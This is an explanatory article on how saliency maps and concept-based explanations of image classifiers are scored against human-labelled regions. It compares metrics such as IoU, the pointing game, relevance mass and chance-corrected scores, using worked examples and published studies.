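# Measuring Whether Explanations of Image Classifiers Match Human-Labelled Concepts

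## Image-classifier explanations, human concepts and what agreement between them means

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one or more categories from a fixed list, such as "boat", "horse" or "bedroom". Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from millions of numbers set during training. Nobody can tell by reading those numbers why a particular picture was classified as "boat". Researchers have therefore developed methods that explain a classifier's output after the fact, and they need a way to judge how good the explanations are. A common check is to compare the explanation with something people have labelled, such as the outline of the boat or a collection of pictures tagged "striped". An agreement score is any number that measures how well the two match.

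### What a classifier computes

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers. In a convolutional network, the type used in most work on this subject, each layer slides small filters across the previous layer's output and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. These responses are called activations. One filter's activations over the whole picture form a grid called a channel or feature map. A unit is any single neuron, channel or other component that gives one activation, or one such grid, per image. The grids usually shrink from layer to layer, so each activation in a late layer describes a large patch of the picture. The last layer gives one number per category, called the class score, and the network chooses the category with the highest score.

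Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, trained a typical image classifier on 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. Each image came with a category name but no information about where the object was. A network trained this way can use anything in the image that predicts the category, including the background.

### Three kinds of explanation

A saliency map is a heatmap that explains a classifier's decision about a single image by giving each pixel a number for its importance to the output.

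Other methods describe the network itself. Some, of which Network Dissection is the best known, attach a word to a single unit. For example, a channel that is active mainly where pictures show wheels gets the label "wheel". Methods of the third kind explain a prediction, or a whole category, in terms of concepts, meaning properties that people can name and label. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a scene classifier whose answer "bedroom" breaks down into a weighted sum of 37 concepts, including +4.2 for a bed, −1.5 for a coffee table and +1.3 for sky. (Some concept methods instead use a concept activation vector, a direction in a layer's activations learned from images with and without the concept.) The weights come from running the trained classifier on a probe dataset, a separate set of concept-labelled images,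 and fitting its answers to the labels. They therefore reflect which things go together in those images, so the surprising positive weight for sky doesn't show that the classifier uses sky.

### Plain gradients and Grad-CAM

The oldest of the common saliency methods starts from a simple case. If the class score were just a weighted sum of pixel values, the weights would tell us how much each pixel counts. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum overall, but close to any one image $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it:

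$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Here $S_c$ is the score for category $c$, and $w$ is its gradient, the list of its derivatives with respect to each pixel. If a pixel's derivative is 2, raising the pixel's value by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.02. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute derivative across the three colours as the pixel's importance. They expected that the pixels where a small change affects the score most would lie on the object.

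A map of the class score's derivatives with respect to each pixel usually looks like scattered dots, denser on the object than elsewhere. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) tracked the derivatives for one pixel while altering an image too slightly for a person to see. The network classified every version correctly, yet the derivatives varied widely. Networks of this kind contain many components that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, so the slope of the score can jump when a component's input crosses zero.

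The layout of the network also adds patterns to the gradient. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives the example of a blank 16×16 image and a 2×2 filter with entries 1, 1, 1 and −1 that moves two pixels at a time. Each pixel meets exactly one entry of the filter, so the gradient is −1 at one pixel in four and +1 at the rest, which forms a regular pattern even though the image is blank.

How much of the speckle is error remains unsettled. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) lists three hypotheses. The first is that the score's slope is jumpy. The second is saturation, where a feature matters a great deal but the score has levelled off, leaving only a small derivative. The third is that the dots are accurate and the network does depend on scattered pixels. Smilkov and colleagues could not rule out the third. They added random noise to the image, computed the map, repeated this about 50 times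 and averaged the results. The averaged maps look cleaner to people, but *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves that taking a gradient amplifies fine detail and that perturbing the input damps it, so we should expect a smoother map whether or not the detail was real.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*, avoids the pixels altogether and works on the last convolutional layer. It has three steps:

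1. For each channel $A^k$ of that layer, compute the derivative of the class score $y^c$ with respect to the activation at every position, and average over all $Z$ positions. This gives one weight per channel: $\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$.
2. At each position, add up the channels' activations multiplied by their weights.
3. Set negative totals to zero, since they count against the category: $L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$.

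Suppose there are two channels, with weights 0.5 and −0.2. A position where their activations are 4 and 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. A position where their activations are 0 and 3 gets −0.6, which is set to 0.

The averaging in step 1 removes most of the jumpiness but lowers the resolution. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last convolutional layer is a grid of 14 by 14 positions, which software stretches to the size of the photograph, producing a few soft blobs. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports that in a classifier of hand signs, each cell of the map covers 16 by 16 pixels, so the map can pick out the hand but not the edges of the fingers. Grad-CAM still separates categories well. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues got nearly the same picture for both animals from guided backpropagation,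 a variant of the gradient method, while the Grad-CAM map for "cat" covered only the cat.

### Human labels and how to measure overlap

Human labels come in several forms. A mask marks every pixel of the concept, a box is a rectangle drawn around it, and a point marks one spot on it. An image-level tag records only that the concept is somewhere in the picture. Only masks, boxes and points give a reference region to compare with a saliency map, but a tag is enough to test whether a unit or a direction responds to the concept.

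Researchers often reuse labels that were made for another purpose. *Explanation Alignment*, by Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, used the bounding boxes that come with the ImageNet photo collection as the "human explanation" for its categories. For a smile detector, it used a mouth region built from two points that mark the corners of the mouth. These are usable substitutes, though no annotator had said that the mouth was the reason for calling a face smiling. Boxes can also include a lot of background, such as the sky around an aeroplane climbing at an angle.

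Let $E$ be the set of pixels that the explanation marks as important and $H$ the reference region. Three ratios describe the overlap:

- Precision, $|E \cap H| / |E|$, is the share of the explanation that lies on the object.
- Recall, $|E \cap H| / |H|$, is the share of the object that the explanation covers.
- Intersection over union (IoU), $|E \cap H| / |E \cup H|$, is the overlap divided by the area that the two cover together.

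If a boat fills 6 pixels of a 16-pixel picture and the explanation marks 4 pixels, 3 of them on the boat, then precision is 3/4 = 0.75, recall is 3/6 = 0.5, and IoU is 3/7, about 0.43. Removing the stray pixel raises precision to 1 but IoU only to 0.5, because half of the boat is still unmarked. An accurate explanation can therefore have a low IoU. A classifier may need only the sail to recognise a boat, and a map that marks exactly the sail will score lower because it leaves out the rest of the boat. Saliency maps also have graded values, so someone must choose the threshold above which a pixel counts as important before any of these ratios can be calculated.

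### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that pools descriptions of small patches over the whole image. It used PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of photographs with boxes around 20 kinds of object. The two classifiers performed similarly on boats, with an average precision (a measure of how well a classifier ranks boat pictures above the rest) of 77.20% for the network and 70.88% for the Fisher vector classifier. The study then computed a heatmap for each picture using layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the classifier to divide the class score among the pixels. The network's heatmaps highlighted the boat, while the Fisher vector classifier's mostly highlighted the water below it.

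The heatmap that highlights the water would score badly against the outline of the boat, but it was probably right about what the Fisher vector classifier used. When Bach and colleagues scrambled parts of images in the order that the Fisher vector heatmaps ranked them, the classifier's scores fell faster than with a random order. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, later tested both classifiers on a picture of a shipwreck on land. The network still used the outline of the wreck as evidence for a boat, while the Fisher vector classifier predicted "aeroplane". One picture is weak evidence, but they report that the Fisher vector classifier depends on water for almost all the boat images in the dataset, so a heatmap that highlighted the hull would have looked more sensible but been wrong about this classifier.

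In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper about language software, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. For images, *EvalAttAI* (2023) describes plausibility scores that count how many important pixels fall inside a region drawn by a person, so these scores measure agreement with human labels. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a test of faithfulness should not use human labels, because labels bring in people's views about what the model *should* do. By that rule, overlap with a human-drawn mask cannot measure faithfulness. The field has not followed this rule consistently. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) lists IoU with ground-truth masks as a measure of "fidelity", next to tests that alter the image.

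Those tests alter the image and measure how the classifier's output changes. In a deletion test, the experimenter removes pixels in order of claimed importance and records the class probability after each step. If the map is faithful, the probability should drop sharply early on, leaving a small area under the curve. An insertion test restores pixels in the same order, so a faithful map should give a large area. For the hand-sign classifier, the deletion area was 0.081 with Grad-CAM's order and 0.211 with a random one. These tests also have a weakness, because a half-erased photograph is unlike anything in the training data and the result depends on what replaces the removed pixels.

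Explanations can agree better with human labels without clear evidence from such tests that they are more faithful to the model. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a brain-tumour classifier with and without an extra objective that keeps Grad-CAM maps consistent when the scan is flipped or cropped. The highest-scoring pixel fell inside the radiologists' tumour outline in 36% of scans with the objective, compared with 27% without it. The insertion score improved from 0.73 to 0.78, the deletion score worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and the score on a test that removes whole regions stayed at 0.57. These changes are no larger than the variation between the study's data splits, so they are best read as inconclusive about whether faithfulness rose or fell.

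### Judging a method and judging a model

People use agreement scores to judge either an explanation method or a model, and do not always say which. To judge a method, the experimenter runs several saliency methods on one classifier and prefers the method whose maps best match the object. This makes sense only if the classifier relies on the object. To judge a model, the experimenter runs one saliency method on several classifiers and prefers the classifier whose maps best match the object. This makes sense only if the method is faithful to all the classifiers, so each use assumes what the other is meant to test.

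The scores were originally used for the first purpose, or to help inspect single images. Bang and colleagues deliberately used them for the second, averaging them over whole datasets to rank classifiers. Their results show how much the scores depend on the explanation method. Across 195 ImageNet classifiers, the average IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2 with plain gradients. With Grad-CAM, it ranged from 0.1 to 0.6 on the 150 of those classifiers that have convolutional layers. The cut-offs also differed, but the classifiers were unchanged. Saliency methods also disagree with one another. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

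A low score therefore has at least two possible causes. The classifier may have used something outside the annotated region, or the map may have failed to show what the classifier used. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) reports cases in which a classifier predicted well while its maps had almost no precision on the annotated region, and either cause could explain them. In the boat example, someone comparing explanation methods would have rejected an accurate heatmap, while someone comparing classifiers would have been right to distrust the Fisher vector model. Distinguishing the two causes required a picture of a boat without water.

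## Scores that compare a saliency map with a labelled region

Precision, recall and IoU first convert a saliency map into a set of important pixels. Other scores use only the map's highest point, keep its graded values, or measure distances. Each score is a reasonable measure of agreement with a labelled region, but two of them can rank the same pair of maps in opposite orders.

Two invented maps make the differences easy to follow. An image has 100 pixels, and the reference region covers 20 of them. Each map divides a total importance of 1 among the pixels:

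- Map A puts 0.2 on each of 5 pixels inside the region and nothing anywhere else.
- Map B puts 0.025 on each of the 20 region pixels and on 9 pixels outside, and 0.275 on one more pixel outside.

If the labelled region is a boat, saliency map A might mark only the sail. Map B might mark the whole boat and some of the water, with its brightest spot in the water.

In the formulas below, $m_i \ge 0$ is the importance of pixel $i$. As before, $H$ is the reference region and $E$ is the set of pixels marked as important. $h_i$ is 1 if pixel $i$ is in $H$ and 0 otherwise.

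### The pointing game

The pointing game depends on a single pixel. Zhang, Bargal and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, counted a hit when the map's highest value lay on a labelled object of the right category, and a miss when it did not. The score for a category is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

and they averaged it over the categories. Map A scores a hit and map B a miss.

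The pointing game needs no threshold and suits images with several kinds of object, where a good map for "elephant" should peak on the elephant rather than the zebra beside it. But the score depends only on where the map peaks. In the 100-pixel image, a map could put 2% of its importance on one region pixel, spread the other 98% evenly over the background, and still score a hit.

Practical details also affect the score. Zhang and colleagues enlarged every labelled region by a margin of 15 pixels because one of the methods they compared produced maps only 7 cells across. This turns an object 30 pixels square into a target about 60 pixels square, with four times the area. *There and Back Again* (2020) uses the same margin. Some methods produce maps with no single highest point. The masks in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) are either on or off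 at every pixel, so the researchers added up masks of four sizes and blurred the sum to get one.

Like any low score, a miss may be due to the classifier rather than the map. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) notes that misses may therefore be the most informative cases.

### Coverage and IoU

Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Interest*, use precision, recall and IoU under names of their own. Saliency coverage ($SC$) is precision, and ground-truth coverage ($GTC$) is recall. If every pixel above zero counts as marked, map A has a saliency coverage of 5/5 = 1 and a ground-truth coverage of 5/20 = 0.25. Map B marks 30 pixels, so its saliency coverage is 20/30 = 0.67 and its ground-truth coverage is 1. A little algebra links the three ratios:

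$$\frac{1}{IoU} = \frac{1}{SC} + \frac{1}{GTC} - 1$$

IoU can therefore never exceed the smaller of the two coverages. Map A has an IoU of 0.25 and map B has 0.67, which reverses their ranking in the pointing game. A low IoU can mean that a map missed part of the object, extended past its edge, or both, so the two coverages are worth reporting separately.

Medical images provide another reason to report coverage and precision separately. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, worked with chest X-rays on which radiologists had drawn large boxes. The disease often fills only a small part of the box. Training a classifier until its map covers the whole box would push the map towards healthy tissue, so they aimed for a concentrated map and reported both scores.

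All three ratios depend on the threshold. For plain gradient maps, Boggust and colleagues set it at one standard deviation above the map's mean. With that threshold, only the pixel with value 0.275 would remain in map B, and the map's IoU would fall from 0.67 to 0.

### The share of importance inside the region

We can avoid the threshold by adding up the importance itself. The same ratio appears in *Score-CAM* (2019) as the energy-based pointing game and in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) as relevance mass accuracy:

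$$\text{mass} = \frac{\sum_i m_i h_i}{\sum_i m_i}$$

This score is the fraction of total importance that falls inside the region: 1 for map A and 0.5 for map B. *Score-CAM* reports averages of 41.3% for plain gradients, 48.1% for Grad-CAM and 63.7% for the method it proposes, over 500 ImageNet photographs with bounding boxes.

A map can reach the maximum ratio by marking a single pixel of the object, because the ratio does not depend on how importance is spread within the region. *CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) therefore treats the ratio as a secondary measure.

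Precision, mass and the pointing game turn out to be closely related. Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026), in *Unpacking the Evaluators*, define a "soft" pointing game by raising each importance value to a power $\alpha$:

$$\frac{\sum_i m_i^{\alpha} h_i}{\sum_i m_i^{\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is the mass score. As $\alpha$ grows, the largest values dominate and the result approaches the ordinary pointing game. When $\alpha$ is close to 0, every marked pixel counts almost equally and the result is close to saliency coverage. These scores therefore differ mainly in how much extra weight they give the brightest pixels. Map B gets 0.67 for $\alpha$ near 0, 0.5 for $\alpha = 1$ and 0.13 for $\alpha = 2$, and its score approaches 0 as $\alpha$ grows further. Map A gets 1 throughout.

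Very bright pixels can also distort the mass score. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) tested the score on ResNet-50, a widely used network, and plain gradients ranked first because a few extreme values dominated the sum. In the *Score-CAM* test, which used another network, plain gradients ranked seventh of eight methods.

*Restricting the Flow* therefore relies on the order of the pixels instead of their values, and the CLEVR-XAI work defines the same score as relevance rank accuracy. If the region has $K$ pixels, take the $K$ pixels with the highest importance and find the fraction that lie inside:

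$$\text{rank} = \frac{|\text{top}_K \cap H|}{K}$$

Since the map now marks as many pixels as the region contains, precision and recall are equal. A rank accuracy of $r$ corresponds to an IoU of $r/(2-r)$ at that threshold. The definition only works if no two pixels have the same importance, which is not true of either example map. With ties broken at random, map A averages 0.37, because 15 of its top 20 pixels are picked at random from those with zero importance. Map B averages 0.66.

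Ranking the pixels removes the problem of extreme values but discards the values themselves. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) argues that the rank score therefore does not reflect how importance is distributed outside the box. Its alternative, the effective heat ratio, divides the importance inside the box by the number of pixels above a threshold. It repeats this at many thresholds, and the score is the area under the resulting curve.

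These formulas also assume one non-negative number per pixel. Many methods produce three numbers, one for each colour, and some produce negative ones. The CLEVR-XAI study reports the best result from ten ways of combining the colours for each method and score, so its figures show what a method can achieve after tuning. Most scores discard negative importance, which means evidence against the category. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) kept it in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, where they joined four photographs into a square, two of them from the target category. They counted positive importance on the target photographs and negative importance on the others as correct, which let them compute recall and accuracy as well as precision. But only four of the methods they tested produce negative values, so they could compute only precision for the rest.

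### Soft versions of IoU

Soft IoU measures overlap without a threshold. Karagoz and colleagues give the usual form:

$$\text{soft IoU} = \frac{\sum_i \min(m_i, h_i)}{\sum_i \max(m_i, h_i)}$$

The result depends on the scale of the map. If we rescale each map so that its largest value is 1, map A has five pixels at 1 and scores 5/20 = 0.25. Map B's pixels, apart from its peak, fall to 0.09, and it scores 1.82/21.82 = 0.08. Map A now scores higher than map B, although map B scored much higher on ordinary IoU.

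Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, removed the dependence on scale. They divide both the map and the region by their totals, so that each sums to 1, and compute

$$\frac{\sum_i \hat m_i \hat h_i}{\sum_i \left(\frac{\hat m_i + \hat h_i}{2}\right)^2}$$

where the hats denote the rescaled values. The score is 1 when the two are identical and 0 when they do not overlap. The formula also works for two saliency maps, and the researchers used it to compare a face classifier's maps for "blond hair" and "male". Map A scores 0.57 and map B 0.52.

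Serianni and colleagues tested the score on pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. When the background matched the type of bird in half of the training images, the score against the bird's outline was 0.72, and accuracy on the group of images classified least accurately was 0.81. When the background always matched, these fell to 0.42 and 0.21. The score fell as it should, but by a much smaller proportion than the accuracy. Serianni and colleagues also point out that every score in this section is limited because a saliency map gives only locations. If a classifier uses the wrong colour or texture in the right place, the score does not change.

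### Hausdorff distance

Overlap scores treat a stray pixel beside the object and a stray pixel in the far corner alike. The Hausdorff distance separates them. For every marked pixel, find the distance to the nearest region pixel, and keep the largest of these distances. Do the same from the region to the marked pixels. The Hausdorff distance is the larger of the two results, so lower is better:

$$HD = \max\left(\max_{e \in E} \min_{k \in H} d(e,k),\ \max_{k \in H} \min_{e \in E} d(k,e)\right)$$

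This score depends on where the pixels are. Suppose the image is 10 by 10 pixels, and the region is a block 4 wide and 5 tall in the top left corner. If map A marks only the left column of the block, the farthest region pixels are 3 columns away, so the distance is 3. Suppose map B covers the block and ten pixels outside it, nine of them along the block's edges. If the tenth touches the block's corner diagonally, the distance is 1.4. If it lies in the opposite corner of the image, the distance is 7.8. One stray pixel can therefore determine the score, regardless of how many others there are. Karagoz and colleagues found that, of the scores they tested, this one was the most sensitive to the choice of threshold.

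They also propose a soft version, which averages the distances between region pixels and all pixels of the map, weighted by importance. Oddly, a map that matches the region perfectly does not get the best value. If the weights sum to 1, a map with all its importance at the middle of a solid region does better, because the middle is closer on average to the other region pixels.

### Opposite rankings in practice

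| Score | Map A | Map B | What makes no difference to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 1 | 0 | Everything except the highest pixel |
| Saliency coverage (precision) | 1 | 0.67 | How much of the region is unmarked |
| Ground-truth coverage (recall) | 0.25 | 1 | How much the map marks outside |
| IoU | 0.25 | 0.67 | Which marked pixels are brighter |
| Relevance mass | 1 | 0.5 | How importance is spread inside the region |
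| Relevance rank | 0.37 | 0.66 | How far apart the values are |
| Soft IoU | 0.25 | 0.08 | How far away the stray pixels are |
| Attention-IoU | 0.57 | 0.52 | How far away the stray pixels are |
| Hausdorff distance (lower is better) | 3 | 1.4 or 7.8 | How many stray pixels there are |

Real methods produce such conflicts too. *WISH* (2026) presents a way to explain single words in the captions that vision-language models write. On photographs from PASCAL VOC, its maps had the highest IoU for all six models, by 1.1 to 10.3 points, but they did not score highest on the energy-based pointing game, probably because they cover the objects more completely but also place more importance outside them, as map B does.

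Karagoz and colleagues examined the conflict between thresholded and graded scores more systematically. They derived outlines, boxes and points from the same masks, then used both kinds of score to rank how well each kind of label fitted each explanation method. The two sets of rankings had a rank correlation of 0.67 for drawings of simple shapes and −0.17 for chest CT scans. On the CT scans, the best-fitting kind of label differed between thresholded and graded scores for three of the four explanation methods.

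### Large regions are easy to hit

If a saliency map carries no information and its peak is equally likely to be at any pixel, its chance of a hit in the pointing game is $g$, the labelled region's share of the image. A uniform map also puts a share $g$ of its importance inside the region. *READ* (2026) uses the same reasoning for video, where an uninformative method's expected score is the share of frames that belong to a labelled step.

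For IoU, let $p$ be the share of the image that the map marks. If it marks pixels at random, about $pg$ of the image falls in both sets, and the two together cover $p + g - pg$. The expected IoU is therefore roughly

$$IoU_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{pg}{p + g - pg}$$

A map that marks pixels at random has an IoU of 0.04/0.36 = 0.11 with the labelled region when each covers a fifth of the image, and 0.64/0.96 = 0.67 when each covers four fifths. A random map therefore gets the same IoU for a large object as map B gets for a small one.

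Marking the entire image gives an IoU of $g$. *Towards Interpretable Visual Decoding with Attention to Brain Representations* (2025) includes this as a baseline for a system that generates pictures from brain recordings. For "scene" regions, which cover most of the picture, the whole-image mask scored 0.605 and the system's attention maps scored 0.198. For faces, bodies and words, which are smaller, the attention maps scored between 0.322 and 0.453 and the whole-image mask scored at most 0.199.

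Attention-IoU has the same bias. Serianni and colleagues call it size-invariant because it stays constant when the map and the region grow together. But when the region covers a fraction $g$ of the image, a uniform map scores $4g/(3g+1)$, which is 0.5 for a fifth of the image and 0.94 for four fifths. Map B's score of 0.52 is therefore barely better than that of a uniform map, which carries no information.

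Researchers have often dealt with this by leaving out large objects, but scores from papers with different size limits are not comparable. Zhang and colleagues report results separately for a "difficult" set, in which the object fills less than a quarter of the image and another category is present. *Restricting the Flow* uses only boxes that cover less than 33% of the image. The *Score-CAM* test allows up to 50%, so a uniform map could have scored up to 50%, and the 41.3% for plain gradients may be no better than chance.

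### Correcting for chance

One correction is to divide the score by its chance level. *CHEM* (2025), a study of invented detail in image processing, does this for the IoU of two maps that mark equal areas, so that 1 means no better than random. Another is to subtract the chance level and rescale, so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

$$\text{corrected} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

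Dividing IoU by its chance value can rank maps differently from rescaling it so that chance scores 0 and a perfect match scores 1. Map A marks 5% of the image and has an IoU of 0.25, which is 6 times its chance value of 0.042. Map B marks 30% and has an IoU of 0.67, which is 4.9 times its chance value of 0.136. Division ranks map A higher, but rescaling ranks map B higher, with a score of 0.61 against 0.22. Division also makes the highest possible score depend on the size of the region. A perfect map scores 9 times chance when the region covers a fifth of the image, but only 1.5 times chance when it covers four fifths.

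In *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, Han and Kim (2026) examined networks that use heart ultrasound to estimate how much blood the heart pumps with each beat. They scored each map by the share of its marked area that fell inside an expert's tracing of the left ventricle, the main pumping chamber. They measured the chance level by scoring random maps the same way, and got 0.164 for adults and 0.124 for children, whose ventricles fill less of the grid. Measuring the chance level is safer than using the ventricle's share of the picture, because the maps have only 7 by 7 cells and a cell counts as ventricle when more than 20% of it lies inside the tracing.

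For one network, dividing scores by chance gave a misleading comparison between adults and children. Its maps scored 4.20 times chance on adults and 4.71 times chance on children, which makes the network look better grounded on children. These figures imply raw scores of about 0.69 for adults and 0.58 for children, which become 0.63 and 0.52 after rescaling, so adults score higher on both measures. Han and Kim's test, in which they replaced the ventricle with scrambled pixels, also favoured adults. The network's estimate moved 6.0 times as much as it did for a control area in adults, but only 3.4 times as much in children.

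Kuroki and Yamasaki apply the subtract-and-rescale idea to IoU over a whole range of thresholds. Their Normalized Region Accuracy (NRA) takes four steps:

1. Mark the top $n$% of the map's pixels and compute the IoU with the labelled mask, for many values of $n$.
2. Plot IoU against $n$ and take the area under the curve, $AUC$.
3. Compute the same area for an ideal map, $AUC_{\text{high}}$, and for a random one, $AUC_{\text{low}}$.
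4. Find where the actual map falls between the two:

$$NRA = \frac{AUC - AUC_{\text{low}}}{AUC_{\text{high}} - AUC_{\text{low}}}$$

Even an ideal map, which ranks every region pixel above every other pixel, has an area well below 1, because it matches the region exactly at only one value of $n$. If the region covers a fifth of the image, an ideal map gets an area of 0.42. If the region covers four fifths, a random map gets 0.43. Without the correction, the random map of the larger region would score higher than the ideal map of the smaller one.

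The correction matters for their data, which include masks for whole objects and for parts such as heads and legs. The average random area was 0.056 for objects and 0.015 for parts, while the average ideal area was 0.220 for objects and 0.089 for parts. An area of 0.05 would therefore be slightly worse than chance for a typical object, but almost halfway from chance to ideal for a typical part.

NRA corrects only for random marking, which is easy to beat. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so Zhang and colleagues added a baseline that always points at the centre of the image. It scored 69.5% on PASCAL VOC and 27.7% on COCO, which has more crowded scenes. With one of their networks, layer-wise relevance propagation scored 68.1% on PASCAL VOC, below the centre baseline, which ignores the classifier. Plain gradients scored 78.6% on PASCAL VOC and 38.7% on COCO. If we rescale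 so that the centre baseline gets 0 and a perfect score gets 1, the gradient scores become 0.30 and 0.15.

In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) required a map to beat three controls: random noise, the edges in the picture, and a blob at its centre. They studied a detector of AI-generated product photographs, using 368 images in which an AI tool had altered a known area. The best of their explanation maps picked out the altered pixels only as well as the centre blob did. However, deleting the areas marked by the explanation map lowered the detector's score more than deleting random areas did, and they found no such advantage for the centre blob.

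### Sorting decisions into eight patterns

Boggust and colleagues use the scores to sort a classifier's decisions, so that people can find the interesting ones among thousands. They combined the coverage ratios with whether the classifier was right, looked through many examples from image and text models, and settled on eight patterns:

| Coverage | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
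| High IoU | Human aligned | Confuser |
| High saliency coverage, low ground-truth coverage | Sufficient subset | Insufficient subset |
| High ground-truth coverage, low saliency coverage | Context dependent | Context confusion |
| Low IoU | Sufficient context | Distractor |

Their image examples use LIME, a method that hides different patches of the picture and estimates how much each patch contributes to the classifier's prediction. They kept the five patches that contributed most.

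- **Sufficient subset:** the classifier correctly recognises a tractor, and the marked area contains only the tyre. The tyre may be enough in this photograph, but a classifier that needs only a tyre could fail elsewhere.
- **Context dependent:** the classifier correctly recognises a streetcar, and the marked area includes both the streetcar and the tracks.
- **Distractor:** the label is "moped", the classifier answers "church", and the marked area is the dome of a church behind the moped. The answer counts as wrong because the dataset allows one label per picture, although both things are there.

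The definitions overlap because a map confined to a small part of the object, like map A, also has a low IoU. An analyst therefore has to check saliency coverage before concluding that the classifier relied on the background.

To try the patterns in practice, the researchers spent 30 minutes with a dermatologist, looking at a network that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two classes, was 0.822. The dermatologist began to trust the network when looking at the human-aligned cases, and was not alarmed by the context-dependent cases, where the map extended into the surrounding skin, because cancer cells can spread beyond the visible edge of a lesion. But in one view of the sufficient-context pattern, which showed ten benign lesions that the network had classified correctly, none of the maps touched the lesion. Nine of the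 pictures contained coloured objects beside the lesion, and the maps mostly marked those objects, which appear only in benign pictures in this dataset. The dermatologist said, "I would discard the model," after seeing how many decisions fell into the background patterns.

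## One agreement score for a whole model

The eight patterns narrow down which decisions are worth reviewing, but a person still has to review them. Bang and colleagues wanted a single number that developers could report beside accuracy. Their measure, explanation alignment, averages a per-image agreement score over a whole dataset. They presented it at a workshop in 2024, and the proceedings came out in 2025.

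### Averaging over a dataset

The calculation has four steps:

1. For each image, choose a reference region that contains the evidence a person would use.
2. Compute the classifier's saliency map, with either plain gradients or Grad-CAM.
3. Score the match between the map and the region, using IoU or the pointing game. Call the result for image $i$ $A_i$.
4. Average over all $N$ images:

$$EA = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i$$

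With the pointing game, each $A_i$ is 0 or 1, so the average is the share of images in which the map peaks inside the region. An average IoU is harder to interpret, because 0.3 could mean an IoU of 0.3 on every image, or a perfect match on 30% of images and no overlap on the rest.

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) had already scored whole networks against people in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*. They compared the gradient maps of 84 ImageNet classifiers with maps of where people had clicked to mark the important parts of an object. They divided the rank correlation between the maps by the correlation between two halves of the human participants, which was 0.66, so a score of 100% means that a network agrees with people as well as people agree with one another. The best network reached 38%, and the most accurate one, which classified 85.8%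 of images correctly, reached 22%. As a control, they used the average of all the human maps as the prediction for every image. Only half of the networks beat this control, which uses neither the image nor a classifier. Explanation alignment is neither scaled by human agreement nor compared with such a control, so it is hard to tell whether a given value is high.

### Digits with a coloured square

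The first experiment used MNIST, a collection of white handwritten digits on black. Bang and colleagues added a coloured square, 5 pixels wide, to the top left corner of each image. They trained one small network on images in which each digit had its own colour (red for 0, orange for 1 and so on) and another on images with random colours. They computed the maps from plain gradients.

| | Trained with random colours | Trained with telltale colours |
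|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the colour matches the digit | 98.1% | 99.6% |
| Accuracy when the colour is random | 98.1% | 46.1% |
| Map peaks on the digit | 69.9% | 4.8% |
| Map peaks on the square | 0% | 93.7% |
| Average IoU with the digit | 0.294 | 0.087 |
| Average IoU with the square | 0.001 | 0.222 |

On images with colours that reveal the label, the network that learned the shortcut is slightly more accurate than the other network, but their explanation alignment scores are clearly different. Someone using alignment to check the networks needs to know where the digit is, but does not have to guess that the square is the problem.

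However, the pointing game exaggerates how much the second network ignores the digit. If the network used only colour, it would get about 10% of the randomly coloured images right, because one colour in ten would match by chance. It got 46.1% right, so the digit's shape must have outweighed a misleading colour in at least a third of the images. Yet the map peaked on the square in 93.7% of the randomly coloured images. A gradient map peaks where the class score is most sensitive to a small change, which may not be the feature that determines the network's answer.

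The first network scored only 69.9% even though its map never peaked on the square, so in the other 30% of images the peak must have been on the black background. This is not necessarily a mistake, because blank space also helps identify a digit. For example, a little ink in the right place would turn a 3 into an 8.

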